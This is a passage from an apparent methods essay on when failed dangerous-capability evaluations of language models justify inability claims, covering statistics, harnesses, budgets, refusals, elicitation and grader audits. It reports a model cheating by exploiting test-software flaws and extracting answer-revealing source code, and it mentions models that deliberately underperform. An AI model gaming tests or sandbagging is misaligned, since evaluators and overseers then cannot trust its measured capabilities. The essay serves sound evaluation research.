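Any claim based on these failures also has to name the harness and the version of the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the simulation, describes the harness as a standard agent that alternates reasoning with actions and has access to Kali Linux, a collection of security tools. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

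### Planning enough attempts

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a hypothesis test. They observe that evaluators readily show that a model can do something, but rarely provide statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at the rates that matter for policy. Their null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at or above a safety threshold, which corresponds to p1 here, and they test whether the results justify rejecting it. This reverses the usual roles, so a run of failures is the significant result, and power is the chance of establishing that an ability is absent when it really is.

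One paper derives exact tests and power curves and applies them to published evaluation data. The tests show that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract does not name the evaluations, so the result is better evidence about common practice than about any particular model.

Ten attempts are too few to show, at the usual 5% error rate, that a model's success rate is below a threshold of 0.05, because a model exactly at the threshold would fail all ten 60% of the time. With 59 attempts, the test can support the claim, but only if the model never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 0.01 would succeed at least once 45% of the time, and the test would then not support the claim. A tester who plans 181 attempts can allow up to four successes, and the same model would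 then pass about 96% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a way to use fewer attempts, the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester updates a ratio after every attempt and stops when it reaches an upper or lower threshold. With the two rates just used, the ratio is the probability of the results if p is 0.01 divided by their probability if p is 0.05. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the tester concludes that the ability is absent if the ratio reaches 19 and abandons that conclusion if it falls to 1/19.

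An unbroken run of failures brings the likelihood ratio to 19 after 72 attempts, and each success cancels about 39 failures. By Wald's approximation, a model with a true rate of 0.01 would need about 107 attempts on average, compared with 181 for the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving, of up to 40%, when the capability is truly absent. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) argue for sequential testing more broadly, saying that a benchmark of fixed size is too large for some purposes and too small for others. The savings matter when one attempt can use 100 million tokens. A tester who stops early can't simply put the final n into the binomial formula, because the stopping rule affects the severity under Mayo's approach.

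Testing many abilities increases the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. If a model has ten dangerous abilities, each at its threshold rate, and a tester allows a 5% chance of error on each, that chance can be as high as 50%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error among the claims, here 0.5% each, which raises the number of failures needed for a threshold rate of 0.05 from 59 to 104. Simes's sorts the results by strength and compares them with a graded series of limits, and is never stricter than Bonferroni's.

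Whether a tester needs to correct for running several tests depends on the claim. Suppose a safety case requires all ten abilities to be absent, and the developer releases the model only if all ten tests come out clean. If even one ability is present at or above its threshold rate, its test would come out clean at most 5% of the time, so all ten would come out clean at most 5% of the time. The tester therefore needs no correction for the joint claim, but does need one if people will rely on the ten claims separately.

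### Attempts that resemble one another

All these numbers depend on the attempts being independent. If a tester sets a model to give its most probable answer every time, a hundred runs of the same prompt are in effect one run. Partial dependence is also common. Five attempts with the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, because the quality of the prompt affects all five.

Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Their correction is the design effect. If a tester makes c attempts with each prompt, and ρ measures how alike those attempts are (0 if they are no more alike than attempts with different prompts, 1 if they always agree), then:

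design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × ρ

The effective number of attempts is the actual number divided by the design effect. Suppose a tester writes 12 prompts, tries each five times, and sees 60 failures. If the attempts are independent, "p ≤ 0.05" passes with a severity of 0.95. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, the effective number of attempts is 20, and the severity drops to 0.64. With ρ = 1, the effective number is 12 and the severity is 0.46. The 0.64 is rough, because the design effect describes the spread of an average and a run of failures is an extreme result. A common model of correlated attempts, in which each prompt has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution, gives 0.75 for ρ = 0.5. Testers rarely know ρ, and they cannot estimate it from a run with no successes.

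Independence also depends on what the claim covers. AISI's ten runs of the network attack may be independent evidence about one model with one harness. If the claim is instead that the model would fail with any harness a competent team could build, all ten runs test only one of those harnesses. AISI allows for a similar problem in its estimates of how long a security task each model can complete, which use shorter tasks. It calculates the uncertainty bands by resampling both the tasks and the runs within each task a thousand times, so that many runs of a few tasks are not treated as many tasks. It also cautions that its estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. More runs of those six would give a more precise measure of how models do on them, but very little evidence about other long tasks.

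### Users who can try many times

A threshold of 0.05 is not strict if a user will make many attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.05 will succeed at least once in 60 attempts 95% of the time. This figure comes from the severity formula, with the user's attempts in place of the tester's. Therefore, n failures in testing offer almost no reassurance about a user who can also make n attempts. The failures do not rule out a success rate of 3/n, and at that rate the user would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

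The threshold therefore has to come from the number of attempts the user can make. Suppose a user will make 100 attempts and we want the chance of any success to be at most 10%. The success rate must then be at most 0.00105, and a tester needs about 2,840 failures in a row to support that claim with a severity of 0.95. For the 32-step attack, at 100 million tokens per attempt, this would take 284 billion tokens for each model.

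Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a similar boundary for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur calculates the most that a single result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. A benchmark of modest size is enough to certify that a category of harm does not occur above a certain rate, but no benchmark of feasible size can rule out very low rates.

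A low threshold is not always necessary. Repeated attempts help a user only if the user can recognise the successful one. Someone who breaks into a network will know it, but someone who asks for a hundred different recipes for a dangerous chemical may be unable to tell which one works. Failed attempts can also prevent further ones. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalise the model for actions that would set off security alerts. In a defended network, a few failures might be enough to get the attacker shut out.

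### From tested tasks to a whole family

The binomial formula bounds a model's success rate on tasks drawn from the same source as the test. Barnett and Thiergart accept statistical predictions of this kind. Whether the results carry over to other tasks is a separate question, which Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) formalize in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They define a capability as a summary of a model's performance over a whole family of tasks, and ask when a finite number of tests can establish it.

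The first case concerns average performance. If testers draw tasks at random from a fixed distribution, the results generalise to further tasks from that distribution, regardless of how the model works internally. Testing is harder when there are several distributions, called environments, such as the mixes of patients that a diagnostic model sees at m different hospitals. If the hospitals have nothing in common, the number of tests needed to estimate the model's performance at all of them to within ε grows at least in proportion to m/ε². No method does fundamentally better than testing each hospital separately. Estimating performance only at the hospital where the model does worst is no easier, because nobody knows in advance which one it is.

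Overlap between the environments makes testing cheaper. The testers can draw cases from one common pool and, for each hospital, give more weight to the cases that are commoner there than in the pool. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed is then at most of the order of:

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here δ is the permitted chance of an error larger than ε, and V, the χ²-radius, measures how far the environments are from the best common pool. V is small when all the hospitals see similar patients, so adding more hospitals requires few extra samples. The same arithmetic applies to an inability claim that covers several settings ("no more than 5% at any of these hospitals"), because it is a claim about a maximum.

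The second case concerns rules that should hold for every task in a family, such as correct addition for all pairs of numbers. Wu and colleagues consider tasks written as strings of n binary digits, of which there are 2^n, and a tester who estimates how many of them a model gets wrong. The model can be any Boolean circuit (a network of simple logical operations) up to a certain size. They prove that no tester who makes T queries can reliably estimate the count to within M if T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2^n.

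The proof compares a model that never errs with one that errs only on a block of 2M + 1 neighbouring inputs, placed at random. With so few queries, the tester misses the block at least three times in four and then sees the same answers from both models, so any estimate will be off by more than M for one of them. For strings of 40 digits, a million queries would not be enough to estimate the number of errors to within 137,000.

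Their model is nearly perfect, with a hidden block of errors. Its reverse is a model that fails almost everywhere, with a hidden block of successes. No feasible number of black-box tests (tests that look only at the model's answers) could distinguish this reversed model from one that fails everywhere. Such tests therefore can't establish that a model cannot solve any task in a family, but 299 failures are enough to support the claim that it solves no more than 1% of tasks drawn at random from that family. That claim may still be too weak for safety purposes, because attackers don't draw tasks at random, and one who found the block of successes could keep using the model on those tasks.

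The impossibility result allows for any model that a circuit of the given size can represent, including some very odd ones. Wu and colleagues point out that the conclusion changes if we know more about the model. Their example is the family of parity functions, each of which computes whether the number of ones among certain input digits is odd or even. Any two different functions in this family disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a model must be computing one of them, twenty random tests will almost certainly show whether it is the right one, since a wrong function has only about one chance in a million of passing them all.

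Real abilities may fall between the two extremes. It would be strange for a model to multiply five-digit numbers correctly only when the first one lies between 40,000 and 41,000, but much less strange for it to exploit one type of software flaw and no others. An evaluator who generalises from failures on some tasks to inability on the rest assumes that the ability is not confined to the untested tasks. Wu and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions about the task family openly. They also suggest choosing each query in the light of earlier answers instead of using a fixed set of questions.

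### Attempts that could not have succeeded

In April 2026, AISI also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). AISI said this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary computer systems. Attempts that end there reveal very little about what the model would do with the physical controls, however many are made. In May, the newer checkpoint completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

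The binomial formula assumes that every attempt gives the ability a fair chance to appear. Its p is the model's success rate with the prompt, tools and budget that the testers used, but the threshold in an inability claim usually concerns the best rate that any method in the stated class could achieve. When these rates differ, more attempts give a more precise estimate of the first but not of the second. Three hundred failures with a poor prompt, for example, are good evidence that the model succeeds no more than 1% of the time with that prompt. However many attempts the testers make, the severity of the test cannot exceed the share of able models in which their method reveals the ability.

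## Which ways of testing would probably have revealed the ability?

More attempts cannot make up for a poor method, so testers have to improve the method, and the right improvement depends on why a model with the ability might have failed. They can take one possible reason, change the part of the test that would cause the failure, and run the same model again. If the score rises sharply, the earlier failure was poor evidence that the model lacked the ability. If the score barely changes, that reason becomes a less likely explanation, but only to the extent that the change was likely to fix the problem.

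### Prompts and repeated attempts

Testers who suspect that the prompt caused the failure can try other prompts. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. Testers read the model's answers to two to five tasks to see how it behaves, refine the prompt and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the other 20–30% for the score they report. Otherwise they might report the score of a prompt that works only on the tasks they tuned it on.

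Tuning the prompt on test tasks is less of a problem for an inability claim, because it makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a tester tunes the prompt on 75 tasks and holds back 25, and the model solves none of the 100. The held-back tasks alone support a success rate of at most 11%, with a severity of 0.95. All 100 support a rate of at most 3% at the same severity. The tester can safely count them all, as long as the final prompt ran on every task, because choosing the prompt with the most successes can only raise the score on the tuning tasks.

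The guide also says that testers may hold the prompt constant when comparing models, but need a prompt that suits the model when they want to know what it can do. Poor results with one prompt reveal little about how a model would do with a better one. A ranking based on the same prompt for every model is therefore weak evidence that a particular model cannot do the task.

Repeated attempts make it less likely that bad luck will hide an ability. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved four of the eight in only one run. Chance may not explain all of the difference between the runs, because Epoch AI did one in a web app and the other with its own software. For a related collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About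 FrontierMath* (2026) sets out a protocol of four runs per problem. A model that solves a problem one time in four would still fail all four runs 32% of the time.

Testers can also let the model submit several answers within one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models this way on five benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best cumulative result ranged from 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. Testers should choose the condition that matches the claim, because someone attacking a network finds out whether an attempt worked, but someone asking a medical question may not.

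These gains are measured by counting an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so they did worse when the researchers scored only the last answer. Testing a claim that a model cannot produce the right answer therefore requires different scoring from testing a claim that it cannot settle on the right answer.

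### Tools and harness

In 2024, Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, built the Naptime harness, which let a model browse code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, as a human researcher would. With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% on the buffer overflow tests in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 in a single attempt, so the tools account for most of its improvement and repeated attempts account for the rest.

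A harness can also affect what a model remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number humans need, so it is not simply the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gave two scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

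With the Standard harness, the model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long (compaction). ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
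|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at the same setting is almost as large. Effort greatly affected the score with the Standard harness but barely affected it with the other. A tester who had only the Standard harness and raised the effort from low to max would have seen the score rise to 62.7% and might have taken that for the model's limit.

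OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the difference in points was even larger in ARC Prize's own runs of Astra.

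ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants a minimal interface that is the same for every developer, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. A low score on this harness supports the claim that a model plays badly when its own notes are its only memory. It is poor evidence of how the same model plays with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparisons between scores from different harnesses are even weaker evidence. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, not 99.9%.

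### Budgets

A model may run out of tokens, time or money before it finishes. To check for this, testers raise the budget and plot the score against it. If the score is still rising at the largest budget they tried, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an experiment of this kind with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both condensed the models' history so that the models could use the larger budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. An average run at the full limit cost AISI about $10.

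AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Such a curve doesn't level off, so testers may run out of money while success is still rising. Irregular proposes choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If every attempt fails, there is no cost per success to calculate, and testers would have to use another model's figure.

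*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives a definition of levelling off. Its measure is the rate of improvement over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the curve counts as level if g is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a curve is level only if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. The table shows the six models' average gain between the largest budget in common use and the one in this study.

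| Benchmark | Budget in common use | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

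On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual token budget, so a failure there is unlikely to be due to too few tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving at the end, although the results look similar in the table and the budget rose by little more than a third. The researchers warn that a flat curve describes their own set-up and does not rule out larger gains with other tools or other ways of using the tokens. A flat curve for an old model is also weak evidence about a new one, since newer models usually solve more tasks with large budgets.

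A curve can also be flat before it rises. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a plot of complete solutions would have stayed at zero up to that point. This is another reason to discount the earlier models' failures at 10 million tokens per attempt.

Testers can estimate in advance whether a token budget could be enough. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest security task that the best models could complete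 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The relationship varies a good deal from task to task, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

### A fixed budget on unsolved mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test whose designers stated the budget and published the failures. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems, all unsolved in August 2026, from those that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

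If we treat the 68 problems as a random sample, a score of zero supports with severity 0.95 the claim that a model solves at most 4.3% of such problems under these conditions. Astra solved 2.9%, and a model with that success rate would score zero about 13% of the time, so the totals alone are only modest evidence that Astra is better than the others.

The two problems that Astra solved are better evidence. Epoch AI made further attempts with varied set-ups, and across these Astra solved one problem six times out of six and the other four times out of four, always for less than $300. The test could therefore reveal a model that reliably solved these problems. The other four models had one attempt each, so their failures are fairly good evidence that they could not solve the problems reliably, though not that they would never solve them.

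Astra solved three more problems in the wider set of attempts, but the cheapest solutions to each cost $363, $405 and $617, so a budget of $300 would have missed all three. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software charged Astra at an older model's rates because Astra's prices were not yet public. Attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572, which makes Astra's failures slightly stronger evidence of inability than the stated budget suggests. However, the software also showed the model a total of about $160 when it had spent $300, so it may have paced itself differently from a model that knew its true budget.

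Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172 failures. The evidence for any one of these problems is still weak. Two failures support only the claim that the success rate is at most 78%, and five lower that limit to 45%. Epoch AI had spent over $220,000 by then, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

### Refusals

A refusal does not show whether a model can do a task. The cleanest solution is for the developer to give evaluators a version of the model without the safeguards that cause refusals. Evaluators can then compare both versions' scores on the same tasks to see how much refusals affected the results. The comparison is imperfect if the developer had to retrain the model to remove the safeguards, since retraining could also change its abilities.

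OpenAI gave evaluators this kind of access in June 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, had both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual restrictions. METR does not report how their scores compared, so its post does not show how large the effect was.

Without such access, testers can at least separate refusals from failures. The International Network suggests reading transcripts, searching them for typical refusal phrases, and using language models to scan many of them, with humans checking a sample of the results. It also asks testers to record whether safeguards were on. It acknowledges that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, some of which are subtle. Reading transcripts will also miss many cases in which a model appears to try but deliberately does badly.

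### Further training

Sometimes no prompt brings out an ability, but a little training does. Testers train a copy of the model on worked examples of the task, then test it on new tasks of the same kind. This method matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's parameters, because anyone who has them can do the same training.

It is hard to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught one. Harding and Sharadin treat success after very little retraining as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. Testers can also train an earlier or smaller model on the same examples. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. Researchers can measure how often training reveals a hidden ability by trying it on models whose abilities they have hidden on purpose.

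Failure after further training is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure after prompting alone. But training can go badly, with too few examples or poor settings, so testers need some sign that it worked. One sign would be improvement on a related task that the model could already partly do.

### Expert effort

A tester with a week and a standard prompt may fail where a specialist succeeds. No AI had solved any of Epoch AI's collection of open mathematical problems until two outside users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then replicated the result in its own harness, according to its *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve the problem at least some of the time.

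So several models, from three companies, could solve the problem before anyone had published a solution by any of them. It is less clear how much the two users' skill contributed, since an ordinary harness was enough once Epoch AI knew that a model could solve the problem. Perhaps the users mainly supplied a reason to keep trying. When Epoch AI launched the collection's website in July 2026, it said it hoped to copy the techniques behind recent AI discoveries in mathematics and publish the results.

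Expert help also makes a success harder to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complains that AI companies and users announce their successes but not their failures, and that outsiders can't tell how much human insight guided the search. If a model's success depended on a mathematician's hints, it refutes the claim that the model cannot solve the problem with expert guidance, but not the claim that the model cannot solve it alone.

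Testers can choose experts who match the people the claim covers. They can also record the score after each week of expert work, which would give a curve like the one for tokens. If the score rises as much in the fourth week as in the first, it is too early to claim that the model cannot do the task.

### Easier tasks and scored steps

An all-or-nothing score gives zero both to a model that nearly finished the task and to one that never started. If testers score intermediate steps or add easier versions of the task, they can see where the model stops and whether it gets further as the budget grows.

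*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured how many of the network attack's 32 steps five models completed as they used more tokens. Three were still completing more steps at 100 million tokens, so they may have failed to finish because the budget was too small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low number of steps. Its failures are much better evidence of inability with that harness, because more tokens had stopped helping long before the end. Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high number.

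Easier tasks also help to check the set-up. If a model fails tasks that older models routinely pass, something is probably wrong with the test, possibly the software that serves the model. The International Network warns that providers may run a model with reduced numerical precision, a shorter memory or a misconfigured message format. It advises testers to try a few tasks first and investigate any large gap between their results and the developer's published scores.

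Scored steps can also separate abilities that a task combines. The Erdős benchmark requires a model both to find a proof and to write it in Lean, and writing it in Lean can be more work. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore be able to find proofs and still score zero. To claim that it lacks that ability, testers would need to have mathematicians read its informal proofs.

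### Faulty tasks and graders

Some tasks have no solution, and some graders reject correct solutions. Failure in such a case is no evidence that a model lacks the ability, because a model that had it would fail too.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the clearest audit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from public Python projects. A model rewrites the code, and software then runs tests that the model never sees. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limits. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs.

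OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), which leaves 56 whose failures count as evidence. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so valid repairs that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, where faults are likely to concentrate, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Still, the 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500.

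The usual check on a grader, seeing whether it passes the reference solution, would have missed the `get_annotation` fault because the original programmer's repair used that name. Testers need a correct solution written independently. Reviewing the tasks by hand is not enough either, since three experts examined every problem to remove faults like these when OpenAI built the set in 2024.

OpenAI did not repair the problems and retest the models, so the audit does not show how far scores would have risen. The audit also found an error that inflated scores. All the advanced models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, which indicates that they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

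FrontierMath does allow a before-and-after comparison, because Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, counts 135 corrected and 12 removed problems out of 350, or 42% in all. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the new one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a similar figure, about 75%, for the corrected tier.

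The score of an unchanged model thus roughly doubled, and the corrections may not account for the whole increase. A score of 35% on 50 problems is 17 or 18 solutions. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved none of the removed problems, and had gone from solving none of the 12 corrected problems to solving all of them, it would have had about 30 out of 43, or 70%. Either nearly every correction turned a failure into a success, or chance and changes in the set-up also helped. Either way, 35% would have been a bad basis for a claim about what GPT-5.5 could not do.

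Testers can also design tasks so that a solution must exist. The maintainers of Epoch AI's open-problem collection estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. The Erdős benchmark largely avoids this by accepting either a proof or a disproof, although a few statements might be impossible to prove or disprove in Lean. First Proof uses problems that its contributors had solved but not published. This guarantees a solution, but human referees have to grade every answer.

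A later success by someone else can also show that a task was solvable. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, five of them in its own attempts with Astra. An OpenAI release of over 700 proofs had settled many of the others. Those proofs do not show that Astra could have solved the same problems.

### Attempts that break the rules

Testers must also decide how to score a model that cheats. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In some attempts it exploited flaws in the test software to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

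METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The estimate supports the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot complete most tasks that take a human 60 hours if cheating counts as failure, but contradicts it under the other two rules. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for testing whether the model did what the task asked. As evidence of inability, though, a cheating attempt resembles a refusal, because the model may have been able to solve the task honestly and did not try. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard such attempts, but when METR did that, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for this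 claim.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concludes, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. A better test would close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so testers could vary the wording as well.

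### What the guidance asks for

The International Network's guide gives advice on eliciting abilities in automated tests and refers readers to AISI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for more detail. It recommends that testers document every prompt and setting they tried, run each task several times, report the reasoning effort, keep full transcripts, and check automatic graders against human judgements. Its best practices also include agreeing on the method and objectives before collecting data. This is particularly important for inability claims, because a tester who can choose the threshold afterwards can always find one that the failures support.

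The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for when a failure is good evidence of inability. It also excludes tests of agents, which use tools over many steps, even though the largest effects of harness and budget come from such tests. For agent tests, it refers readers to other documents, including METR's example protocol.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets more general requirements. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires developers to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a failed test, internal validity would mean that the model caused the failure, not the grader or the harness. External validity would mean that the model would also fail under the conditions in which people will use it. These criteria are close to the requirements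 for a severe test, but they do not specify how many attempts, which tools or how large a budget would be enough.

AISI is working on a more specific standard, a "minimum informative budget", which it sets by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as compute increases. A similar rule could apply to prompts, expert time and further training. A claim would then include how far the testers raised each one and how much the last increase improved performance. The table below lists what a null result supports with and without each design.

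| Design | Error it probes | Null result without it supports | Null result with it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several prompts, tuned on separate tasks | Poor prompt | The model fails with this prompt | The model fails with prompts that comparable effort would find |
| Repeated attempts and submissions | Bad luck | The model does not succeed nearly every time | The success rate is below a stated threshold |
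| Suitable tools and memory | Missing tools or a weak harness | The model fails with this harness | The model fails with the harnesses tried, and probably with similar ones |
| Budget raised until scores level off | Exhausted budget | The model fails at this budget | More tokens or time would probably not help with this set-up |
| Version without refusals | Refusal | The model does not do the task when asked | The model fails when it attempts the task |
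| Further training on examples | Ability that prompts do not reach | The model fails as released | The model fails even after the stated amount of training |
| Expert effort | Unskilled testers | The model fails for ordinary testers | The model fails for people no more skilled than the experts |
| Easier tasks and scored steps | Near misses, or a broken set-up | The model did not finish | The model stops at a known point, in a test that works on easier tasks |
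| Independent solutions and grader audits | Impossible tasks or faulty graders | The software did not accept an answer | The model did not give a correct answer |
| Loopholes closed, and rule-breaking scored in more than one way | Cheating in place of an honest attempt | The model did not solve the task within the rules | The model fails when it has to solve the task honestly |

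## How can one measure whether a test would have caught the ability?

Even after all these improvements, a tester may not know how often a test would find an ability in a model that has it. To estimate this, the tester can run the test on positive controls, which are models known to have the ability, using the same prompts, tools, budget and scoring. The share of able models in which a method reveals the ability is its detection rate, s. Suppose testers want to claim that a new model cannot exploit buffer overflows. They run their test on ten older models that have exploited them elsewhere, and it finds the ability in six. Their best estimate of s is 0.6, so even a long run of failures by the new model would be fairly weak evidence.

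Drug trials have the same problem. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US drug regulator's text of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If patients do equally well on a new drug and an established one, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. Finding that one drug is better shows that the trial could detect a difference. Similarly, a model's success shows that the test can bring out the ability, but its failure does not.

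The FDA text allows researchers to infer assay sensitivity if similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and the new trial is of high quality and closely follows their design. Similarly, if a test found an ability in earlier models that had a full set of tools and 100 million tokens, that result does not establish that the test would find the ability with a bare prompt.

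For depression, anxiety and several other conditions, drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. According to the FDA text, if this happens more than occasionally and nothing about the trials explains it, only a trial that shows the new drug to be superior can be interpreted. By the same reasoning, if a testing method often misses abilities that models have, testers can learn something from a model's successes but very little from its failures.

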